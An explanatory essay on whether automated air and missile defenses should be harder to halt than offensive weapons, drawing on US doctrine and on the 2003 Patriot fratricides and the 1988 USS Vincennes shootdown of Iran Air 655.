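# Should automated air and missile defenses be harder to halt than offensive forces?

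## How automated air defenses fire, and the ways to stop them

Automated air and missile defenses use radar and computers to find incoming aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones, work out which ones threaten something worth protecting, and shoot them down. Patriot, which the US Army introduced in the 1980s, fires guided missiles from launchers on trailers. Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, defends a ship at close range. The small crews that run these systems can let the computer fire by itself or approve each shot. In either case, the crew or a higher commander can order the firing to stop.

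A halt is any order or control that stops an automated weapon from firing. It can apply to a single engagement or a whole force. Armed forces have several kinds of halt, with names that outsiders easily confuse. The kinds differ in what happens to a missile already in flight. The settled view is that offensive weapons should be easy to halt, but the same reasoning may imply that defensive weapons should be hard to halt.

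### Why stopping is usually the easy part

The stop-launch asymmetry is the principle that starting an attack should need more authority than stopping one. The standard example is the Minuteman, the American land-based nuclear missile. The Air Force does not publish the details of the launch procedure, but public accounts agree on the outline. A crew of two officers in an underground launch control center must act together to send a launch command. In normal conditions, a second crew in a separate center must send the same command before the missiles leave their silos. If only one crew has sent the command, one other crew in the squadron can inhibit it.

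The main reason is that a commander who wrongly stops a launch can order it again an hour later, but nobody can call a Minuteman back. The rule of concurrence also filters out mistakes. If each crew has one chance in a thousand of taking a false order for a real one, and the crews err independently, the chance that both do so is one in a million. However, a genuine order is about twice as likely to fail, since either crew can refuse. Nuclear planners can accept that risk as long as they can still launch later, but that assumption is weaker when enemy missiles are already on their way to the silos.

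In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use (cited in Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Since that promise applies equally to starting and stopping, the extra difficulty of launching comes from the procedure.

Some offensive weapons cannot be stopped after release. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes an American bomb that scatters forty small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition searches for its own target, and they strike within seconds. Watching and aborting every one would take forty operators. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, concludes that a blanket duty to be able to deactivate such weapons is neither realistic nor desirable. If he is right, the case for strict requirements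 on the launch decision is stronger, because no one can intervene afterward.

Defense seems to reverse this reasoning. The enemy has usually fired before an air defense crew has to decide anything. The crew then has only the engagement window to respond, the time between detecting a threat and the last moment an interceptor can reach it. If someone halts the defense during that window and a warhead gets through, resuming fire a minute later won't protect the people below. A false halt, one that stops a defense from engaging a real threat, is then as irreversible as an attacker's mistaken launch. On this argument, air defenses should be easy to fire and hard to stop.

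Shooting down an airliner, or one's own or allied forces, is also irreversible. The air defender therefore faces two irreversible errors, firing at the wrong target and failing to fire at a real threat, while the silo officer faces only one. Irreversibility alone doesn't determine which error the air defender should try harder to avoid. That depends on how often each happens and how many people it kills.

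US doctrine leans toward the reversed principle in some places without adopting it. The clearest signs are the rules on who may authorize fire in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017). Lower ranks may authorize fire when there is less time to decide and the target is less likely to have friendly people aboard. The smallest short-range units may decide to fire on cruise missiles and drones, and a missile battery may decide to fire on ballistic missiles. For enemy aircraft, the decision normally stays with a sector commander or someone more senior. These rules make it easier to fire but don't change how hard it is to stop.

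The rule on air defense warnings is a closer match. The commander of air defenses in a theater sets a baseline warning of white, yellow or red, based on how likely an attack is. Regional and sector commanders may raise the warning for their own areas but may not lower it, so lowering a warning takes more authority than raising one. But the Joint Chiefs say a change of warning should not automatically prescribe any particular action, so the rule governs alertness and affects firing only indirectly.

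Anyone who wants halts on defensive weapons to be "harder to trigger" could mean several things:

- Fewer people may order the halt, for example a battalion commander and no longer any member of the crew. This removes some panicked or careless halts. It also means that the operator who notices a friendly aircraft on the screen has to persuade somebody else.
- More people must agree. The Minuteman arithmetic then works on the halt. If each of two officers would wrongly stop the defense in one raid out of a hundred, requiring both cuts the rate to one in ten thousand, provided that they err independently. Two officers who look at the same faulty radar picture do not. And if each would also miss a necessary halt once in a hundred times, the rule nearly doubles the misses.
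- The order takes longer to authenticate. Codes and callbacks guard against an enemy who forges a halt to disarm the defense, which is a serious concern for networked systems. But a check that lasts forty seconds is no use against an interceptor that flies for twenty.
- The halt covers less. It might apply to one target, one type of aircraft or one block of airspace while everything else stays under protection.

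Narrowing the scope has an advantage over the other three. It makes a mistaken halt less costly without slowing down a correct one.

### From detection to intercept

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a power plant, an antenna mast, a control van for the crew, and up to eight launchers. In its field manual on air and missile defense, the U.S. Army (2020) divides every engagement into the same steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess.

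When a ballistic missile heads for an airfield, the radar picks up a return, and the computer turns successive returns into a track, a moving symbol with a position, speed and heading. The next step is identification, where the worst mistakes start. Ballistic missiles are easier to identify than aircraft because they follow a distinct flight path, and the Army advises commanders to base the rules for engaging them on that path. Friendly and enemy countries may fly the same model of aircraft, so crews rely on electronic identification codes, visual recognition, and agreed routes and altitudes. Once the missile is identified, the computer estimates its impact point and time of arrival and matches the missile with a launcher.

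The crew's choice of mode makes little difference until this point. In semi-automatic mode, the screen shows a proposed engagement, and a person must approve it before an interceptor launches. In automatic mode, the interceptor launches unless a person prevents it. In both modes, the radar then supports the interceptor in flight, and the crew assesses the result and decides whether there is time for another shot.

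When a distracted, confused or overloaded operator does nothing, a defense in semi-automatic mode is in effect halted, while one in automatic mode fires. Making halts harder to trigger therefore does little in semi-automatic mode, where the most likely false halt is an operator failing to approve a shot when nobody has ordered a halt. Preventing that would require making approval easier.

The same contrast exists between a battery and its headquarters. Under what the Joint Chiefs call centralized control, a battery must request permission for each target, to avoid hitting friendly aircraft, and cannot fire if the request goes unanswered. Under decentralized control, the battery can keep firing unless headquarters intervenes, which it does only by exception, for instance to protect a friendly aircraft. This increases the chance that a hostile target comes under fire as soon as it is in range.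 In "autonomous operations", a unit has lost all contact with its headquarters, so its own commander decides on every shot and every halt. The term has nothing to do with computers.

Crews resort to automatic mode mainly because of saturation attacks, in which more weapons arrive at once than people can handle one by one. Suppose the engagement window is forty seconds and an operator needs eight seconds to check and approve each target. The operator can approve only five targets in that time, so a sixth missile gets through however good the interceptors are. The Army expects enemies to attempt this by firing more missiles than a defense can engage, or by combining ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones from different directions at nearly the same time.

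Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, says a sailor normally controls the Phalanx gun directly and turns on its automatic mode when there are more threats than a person can track and engage. Navy ships have used Phalanx in recent years against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system also have an automatic mode for large raids. Work notes that both can return quickly to human control, which he thinks is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. US policy calls such weapons operator-supervised.

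*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, which includes an operator's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which is trust in how the machine will perform. Every halt is a form of direct control. When a raid leaves operators only seconds to act, or the rules make halting difficult, safety depends more on indirect control, and therefore on testing and design completed years earlier.

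### The halts in US doctrine

The U.S. Army distinguishes the weapons control status, a standing order that tells all units in an area how freely they may fire, from fire control orders, which deal with particular cases. The theater's air defense commander, or a subordinate with delegated power, declares the status for a given area and time, and may apply it to one weapon system, one volume of airspace or one type of aircraft. The table gives the Army's definitions of the three statuses and of the fire control orders that stop fire, followed by two things a crew can do to its own equipment. THAAD, in the fifth row, is the Army's high-altitude defense against ballistic missiles.

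| Halt | What it stops | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Fire at targets that the crew has positively identified as friendly | The definition has no rule for them |
| Weapons tight, the normal status | Fire at anything that the crew has not identified as hostile | The definition has no rule for them |
| Weapons hold | All fire except in self-defense or on orders from higher authority | The definition has no rule for them |
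| Cease fire, or cease engagement | The firing sequence against one designated target, which the crew may go on tracking | They continue and may intercept |
| Engage hold (Patriot and THAAD only) | Automatic fire at one specified target | They continue and may intercept |
| Hold fire | Firing, in an emergency | The crew must prevent the intercept if that is technically possible |
| Switch from automatic to semi-automatic | Launches that no operator has approved | Not a fire control order; they probably continue |
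| Shutdown | All fire by that unit, and its radar coverage | Not a fire control order; the outcome depends on the missile |

The names of these orders are misleading, because "cease fire" sounds like the strongest but allows an interceptor already in flight to continue. The Army gives it the same definition as "cease engagement", and its usual purpose is to keep two systems from shooting at the same target. An officer who sees an interceptor closing on a friendly jet needs "hold fire", the only order on the list that affects a missile already in the air.

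Even then the Army requires only what is technically possible, which depends on how the missile finds its target. Some interceptors, including Patriot's, need support from a ground radar during flight. That connection may give the crew a way to intervene, though how well it works varies with the type of missile and the seconds left. The shoulder-fired Stinger guides itself after launch, and its operator can no longer influence it. With such a weapon, the only way to halt fire is not to launch the next missile.

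The method of fire determines how many interceptors are in the air when a halt order comes. In "shoot-look-shoot", the crew fires once, checks the result, and fires again only if the target survived, which leaves a pause in which a halt can take effect. A "ripple" sends two or more interceptors at set intervals, so a prompt halt may prevent the later launches. A "salvo" sends two almost together when there is no time to check between shots. Under heavy attack, units with weapons like Stinger may fire at one target and immediately turn to another without checking the first. A shorter engagement window therefore makes it more likely that the interceptors can no longer be stopped when someone discovers a mistake.

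Engage hold is the most precise of these orders. It stops the computer from firing at a single target and leaves automatic fire running against all the others. The Army uses it mostly to avoid wasting a second interceptor on a target that another missile is about to hit. In principle, it could also protect a doubtful track during a raid while barely weakening the rest of the defense, as long as someone has noticed the doubt.

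Switching to semi-automatic mode is a broader step, because a person must then approve every later launch. That may do no harm in a small raid. In a saturation attack, it restores the approval bottleneck that automatic mode was meant to remove, so a switch made to save one aircraft can act as a false halt for every target the operator does not reach in time. An interceptor already in flight will presumably continue, since the mode determines who approves a launch and does not affect guidance.

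Shutting down the system is the bluntest way to halt it. An interceptor in flight that depends on the radar loses its support, and unlike in a controlled abort, nobody steers the missile away or destroys it on command. Other units and civilian authorities also use air defense radar data to warn people to take shelter, so switching off the radar can remove part of the warning along with the defense. A crew that stops firing but keeps its radar on can still supply that data.

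The three weapons control statuses act more slowly because they set rules in advance for whatever appears. Even under weapons hold, the strictest status, a unit may shoot in self-defense, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat that right as inherent in all weapons control procedures. They describe self-defense as friendly units defending themselves against direct attacks or threats of attack. Read literally, this lets a battery under weapons hold shoot at a missile heading for its own radar, but the battery would need an order from above to shoot at one heading for a town a few miles away, unless the theater's rules of engagement allow more.

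The exception therefore protects only a narrow group, but it can apply broadly because it depends on what the crew believes at that moment. If the software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile diving at the battery, the crew can fire at it under weapons hold without breaking the rules.

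## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: automatic fire on friendly aircraft and a partial halt

A Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a friendly aircraft during the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over the next ten days, another Patriot battery locked its radar on an American jet, whose pilot fired on the battery, and a third battery shot down a US Navy fighter. Commanders had halted one part of the system by then, but the Navy pilot died because another part was still running.

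The United States had sent up to 40 Patriot batteries and four allies another 22, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. The batteries were there to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties through the same airspace in 30 days.

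### The Tornado and the self-defense rule

The Royal Air Force Tornado, a two-man strike aircraft, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both men. The battery's screen had shown the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the Patriot crew. They sent an electronic request for identification, got no reply, and fired.

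The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes, including the criteria the Patriot computer used to recognize hostile missiles. These were based on flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an identification reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending toward an airfield could meet them. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

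A fault aboard the Tornado probably caused the missing reply. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted identification code called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before takeoff, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. The battery could not try Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the battery therefore relied on a single source of identification, which failed.

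The crew also received no data on the wider air picture. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters through a neighboring battery's radio. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, notes that the other Tornado in the pair had a working identification system. The crew might have overruled the computer if they had known that two aircraft were coming in to land together.

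The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board believed that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

A compulsory wait before firing, which is a kind of temporary halt, might have saved the Tornado. UPI (2003) describes a 1990s simulation that tested such a wait on aircraft. Friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft did so for at least 90. When crews waited 60 seconds before firing, the likelihood of fratricide fell by 86 percent, and no additional hostile aircraft got through. Waiting is harder to justify when a missile appears to be diving at the radar. A 60-second wait would have used up the whole minute that the Patriot crew had, and a real anti-radiation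 missile would probably have hit them.

Investigators did not blame the crew. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defense rules. But the British board found that the rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing in self-defense at a friendly aircraft that the computer had mislabeled.

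The battery kept its authority to fire in self-defense despite several restrictions that night. Patriot had no mission against aircraft. According to The Cove, the battery was under weapons tight, so it could fire only at targets it had identified as hostile, but it relied on the computer's label for that identification. Losing its data link did not narrow its authority to defend itself. Even weapons hold would have made no difference, because it has the same self-defense exception.

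### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which wrecked the radar but hurt nobody. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, a newsletter article that draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, reports that the Air Force called the attack accidental because the pilot did not know the radar was American. Another F-16 pilot said, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more."

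UPI, citing the Washington Post, reported that the Patriot's crew had taken cover from artillery and left the battery in automatic mode. That report appeared before the investigations were complete, so it is weaker evidence than the findings on the Tornado. If it is right, the battery could still fire, but nobody was at the console to halt it.

The F-16's missile had much the same effect as a shutdown. It removed the danger to friendly aircraft but also took that radar out of the defense against ballistic missiles. It was a real anti-radiation missile, the threat the self-defense rule was meant to counter, and a friendly aircraft had fired it.

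### What the standby order switched off

Shortly after the loss of the Tornado, a British commander, Group Captain Simon Dobb, said that the Americans had re-evaluated Patriot's rules of engagement. He assured his aircrews that there was no danger of another accidental engagement. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed account of what had changed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its operators after the war. He writes that commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby, while the computers could stay in automatic mode.

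A Patriot fires by itself only if its computer is in automatic mode and at least one launcher is ready. The standby order took the launchers out of ready status but left the computer in automatic mode, so it could still select a target and lacked only a ready launcher to fire. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement. That look had to happen before anyone ordered a launcher to ready, because after that order the system could fire without further approval.

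On 2 April, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier, with his squadron commander in a second jet. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command center, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front detected the track and concluded that a missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that these reports made everyone increasingly confident that the missile was real.

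The tactical director, the officer running the battle from the command center, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Two interceptors launched, and White was killed.

Other accounts support Hawley on the central point. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary, in which the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and two interceptors followed. The summary adds that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status but doesn't explain how. Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, writes in *Blue On Blue* that unnamed sources said the order to bring the launchers up set off an automated launch. The Washington Post describes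 the order as one to launch two missiles, which would make the shot deliberate, but Central Command's wording fits Hawley's version better.

Trench Art says that commanders barred crews from using fully automatic launcher modes after White's death. This is consistent with Hawley if commanders gave two orders, one putting launchers on standby after the Tornado and another banning automatic operation after the F/A-18. Automatic fire against ballistic missiles was therefore still on when White was shot down. If commanders had already switched to semi-automatic mode, a person would still have had to approve the computer's proposal to fire after the order to ready the launchers.

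In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Hawley's paper, calls both shootdowns "normal accidents", meaning failures that become likely in complex systems whose parts affect one another so quickly that people have little time to intervene. The link between readying a launcher and firing it left the tactical director no time to intervene.

Two batteries and a command center agreed about the track, so commanders did get their second look. That agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the center had heard about the track from the first battery. Hawley also attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, which can mislead several radars at once. The crews therefore lacked the independence that the Minuteman's two-crew rule depends on.

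Sources disagree on whether White's jet appeared on the radar screen. Riggs's sources said that the radar displayed the F/A-18 as a missile. Hawley says that there was no object behind the track, and that the interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker, and found the F/A-18 there. If Hawley is right, only a halt on fire at ballistic missiles could have saved White. Better identification of aircraft would not have helped, because nobody was aiming at an aircraft.

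A halt after launch had little chance of working. Patriot's hold fire order includes a command that destroys interceptors in flight, but White was dead six seconds after radioing that he had seen two missiles launch, according to UPI. An Army board still recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. Hawley calls the board's recommendation hindsight bias, and Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

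White's squadron commander survived partly because another crew hesitated. Riggs reports that the commander's jet also appeared as a ballistic missile on the screen of a battery about 100 miles to the south. That crew had orders to launch, but they were farther back and had more time, so their officers waited to examine the flight data. The next day, the battery that had fired on White saw fifteen missile tracks at once. It had lost contact with the command center and had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. If one of them had been an Iraqi missile, holding fire would have been a false halt.

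Self-defense was still permitted on 2 April. Riggs's sources said the predicted impact point was the battery's own position, so a stricter weapons control status would not have prevented this shot either. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, ended the exception only after White's death, when it denied them all authority to fire, "even in self-defense". They then needed specific authorization for each engagement.

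### Why the operators did not intervene

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind the fratricides. Mode 4 friend-or-foe identification performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defense systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. The board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but thought it poorly suited to a war with nine ballistic missile engagements and 41,000 friendly sorties. It recommended giving operators more control over major system actions.

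*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two were fratricides, so 18 percent of engagements hit friendly aircraft. Those two aircraft were shot down over the course of 41,000 sorties, a rate of about one in 20,000. When there are thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a tiny rate of misidentification makes friendly aircraft a large share of the targets engaged.

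The sortie figure shows how small the risk was on an average flight, but the 18 percent is more relevant to an operator judging a proposed engagement, because it is roughly how often such engagements turned out to be wrong. It comes from only eleven cases, so the rate in another war could be very different. An operator who knew that about one engagement in five was wrong would have had good reason to check the track, but the Army had taught crews the opposite.

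Hawley blames decisions made long before the war. Patriot's automatic mode used engagement logic from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft could be in the way. Patriot worked in crowded lower airspace, and its first users had guidance not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and its apparent success made the Army complacent. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training didn't cover it.

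Training emphasized routine drills over judgment, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. This weakens the case for relying on an operator's power to halt, which does little good if the operator has no basis for deciding when to use it. Hawley had warned the Army about this in 1992, so he has a stake in the argument. But the Army's board also criticized the crews' limited training, and the Defense Science Board separately called for more operator involvement.

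The Defense Science Board's remedy is less simple than it sounds. Hawley argues that people are very bad at watching a reliable machine for long periods and then stepping in during an emergency, but he also thinks automation is necessary against large missile raids. He proposes training operators longer on difficult cases so that they learn when to trust the computer.

### What a stricter halt would have cost

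Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was assigned to defend. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and reported that none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. According to Riggs, Army commanders credited the first intercept, on 20 March, with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

There was reason to doubt such claims at the time. The Los Angeles Times noted that the Army had cut its count of warheads destroyed in the 1991 war from 45 to 24, and that independent analysts had found almost none. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who led much of that criticism, pointed out that the 2003 missiles were easier targets than Scuds. But the Defense Science Board had observations from other sensors for eight of the nine engagements, and it described its count as conservative. Its assessment is much better supported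 than the wartime claims, although the full report is classified.

Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional review of Patriot's record in 1991, said the system should have been stood down after the Tornado until someone knew what had gone wrong. A complete halt would have saved White. Whether it would have saved lives overall depends on the missiles that came afterward, but the Defense Science Board's public summary gives no dates for the nine engagements.

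The two fratricides killed three people. Halting Patriot for the whole campaign would have prevented those deaths, but it would have increased the total if the nine missiles had then killed more than three people. That seems likely to me for missiles aimed at crowded bases, though there's no way to know how many would have hit anything.

Narrower halts might have avoided the choice. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft, since no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war. A Pentagon official told UPI that crews could screen out aircraft as targets. But a ban on firing at aircraft would not have protected either jet, because the crews believed they were firing at missiles. The halt needed to cover the types of missile that the computer was reporting by mistake.

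Barring self-defense fire at anti-radiation missiles would have saved the Tornado's crew. In hindsight it would have added very little risk, since none of the investigations mentions an Iraqi anti-radiation missile attack on a Patriot battery, but commanders could not be sure in March that no such attack would come. A battery that loses its radar can no longer protect anyone else, so a successful attack could have endangered the people it defended as well as its own crew. Tightening the computer's criteria to fit Iraq's weapons, as the British board recommended, would have carried less risk.

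Requiring a person to approve each shot at a ballistic missile would probably have given the F/A-18 a better chance. Riggs's sources said a tab on the operator's screen could have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check. If Hawley is right that the track was entirely false, the speed might still have looked like a missile's.

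Hawley thinks there would often have been no time to ask an Air Force controller for that approval. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes and that of the longer-range Al Hussein at six to seven. The engagement window is shorter than that. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too fast for direct human control. Nine missiles in 30 days is far from a saturation attack, though, and an operator with one target on the screen might have managed a brief check, which would have taken less time than asking a controller.

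The Air Force nevertheless imposed that requirement after White's death. Hawley writes that the requirement took Patriot out of the fight and that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Patriot batteries did not fire again during the invasion, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to stop.

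## Aegis: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

The Patriot interceptors that killed Nathan White launched because an order to get ready also allowed the computer to fire. On two American cruisers with Aegis, the Navy's main air defense system, a person wrongly decided to fire, though neither captain needed anyone's permission to hold fire. USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet in 2024.

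Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers, displays and missile launchers. The crew runs it from the combat information center, a room of consoles inside the ship. In both incidents the ship fired SM-2s, guided missiles used against aircraft and cruise missiles.

### Rules that the crew sets in advance

Aegis crews can set rules in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine, for how the computer treats any track that meets certain conditions. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) lists some of the rules Vincennes was using. One made the ship query tracks for identification codes every minute. Another labeled an unidentified aircraft an assumed enemy if it was at least 30 miles away, at least 55,000 feet up and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Others alerted operators to tracks coming toward the ship.

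Crews can set rules for firing in the same way. Scharre describes four settings in *Army of None*. In manual, operators carry out the engagement themselves. In semi-automatic and "Auto SM", the computer does more of the preparation, but a person still makes the launch. Only "Auto-Special" is fully automatic, and it applies to any target that meets the rule's conditions. The people who write an Auto-Special rule therefore make much of the decision to fire before any target appears. A rule that covers only very fast, very low missiles is unlikely to lead to an airliner being hit, but a person then has to decide whether to fire at every other threat.

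A separate key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, disables the launchers. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a story by a US Navy commander, imagines an American destroyer near a Chinese-held reef with the switch set to inhibit and the computer set to ask permission before each engagement. Montgomery describes these settings as standard practice in peacetime. Supersonic missiles hit the ship less than five seconds after the crew sounds the alarm. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that the practice has ever led to the loss of a ship, but it illustrates a real risk that an attack will begin while the halt is in force and nobody will lift it in time.

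The switch stops launches. In the final stage of its flight, an SM-2 homes on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target, so a crew could in principle cut off its guidance by switching off that beam. The missiles that Vincennes fired took 21 seconds to reach the airliner.

Almost no weapon on Vincennes could fire by itself that day. One of its two Phalanx guns was broken, and the other was in automatic mode with its firing on hold. Only the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons for him, could release missiles, and the captain had to turn a key.

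### Iran Air 655: what Aegis showed and what the crew believed

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes and a second American ship were firing at Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Captain Will Rogers of Vincennes had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an assault around the 4 July holiday. Ships in the region had orders to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". During the gunfight, Vincennes had moved to within a mile of the center of the airway to Dubai, so an airliner following its normal route would appear to fly almost straight at the ship.

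Investigators reconstructed the next seven minutes from interviews and the ship's data tapes. Times below are local to Iran, and distances are in nautical miles from Vincennes.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, 900 feet up | The crew treats the new track as a possible enemy |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, about 6,200 feet, no military code | An operator reports a military code and calls the aircraft an F-14 |
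| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire and orders a radar lock on the aircraft |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports that the aircraft is descending reach Rogers soon afterward |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet, 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key |
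| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | Two SM-2s hit the aircraft |

The airliner never descended before the missiles hit it. All 290 people aboard died.

The F-14 label came from an identification query aimed at the wrong place. The operator responsible for identification selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept listening for replies at the distance of the airport while the plane flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, and investigators thought he had probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

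The ship's displays made the altitude mistake hard to notice. The large screens in front of Rogers could show a track's position, course and speed, but not its live altitude, which appeared as a number on individual consoles. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on an adviser for the air picture. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names the adviser as Commander Lustig. He passed on a petty officer's shouted reports of a rapid descent without checking the altitude on the console directly in front of him.

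Investigators never fully explained those reports. The petty officer might have read out the range, which really was falling, and others might have heard it as altitude. Navy doctors suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was sure an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously interpreted the data to fit that belief.

The crew may also have mixed up track numbers. Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, but the number changed to 4131 after another American ship, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft. A British warship then used 4474 for a friendly strike jet more than 100 miles away. An operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, while the jet was flying at 448 knots. Vincennes later reported that the supposed F-14 had been flying at 445 knots. Investigators ruled out a mix-up because 4131 never referred to two aircraft. Someone could still have looked up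 the old number, but nothing in the timeline connects the operator's reading to the reports that Rogers heard.

Senior officers disagreed about whether correct information would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was still closing on the ship, had come from a military airfield during a battle, was ignoring warnings and, at 13,000 feet, was low enough to attack.

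Crowe was right that the Aegis data did not prove the aircraft harmless, and he pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. But Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals, so he was still weighing evidence. A report that it was climbing might have made him wait longer.

### Who was in a position to stop Vincennes

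Rogers had little time left to wait. The aircraft needed about a minute and a half to fly from 20 miles away to 10. He believed his missiles became less reliable inside 10 miles, and an Iranian aircraft with Maverick missiles could have fired from 13 miles. A compulsory wait like the one in the 1990s Patriot simulation would not have shown that the Airbus was harmless, since its normal route led toward the ship.

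Vincennes warned the aircraft nine times over two distress frequencies. Fogarty thought the pilot, who was climbing and talking to air traffic controllers, probably wasn't listening to the civilian distress frequency. He also found that the Navy's standard warnings didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

The task force commander in Bahrain could have refused when Vincennes asked for his agreement, but he agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. His own ship's data link was down, so he relied on what Vincennes told him by voice and couldn't verify it in the time available. His agreement therefore gave Rogers no independent check on the F-14 label. The Patriot command center made the same kind of mistake in 2003.

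Crew members on USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had their own view of the aircraft and saw it climbing. One sailor judged it to be a regular pilgrimage flight, and another said he had reported this to the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. An observer recalled yelling in the ship's combat information center about a commercial aircraft. Another crew member, whose name the Navy removed, decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. But one of the reasons he gave was the F-14's abilities against ships, which suggests he had accepted that the aircraft was an F-14.

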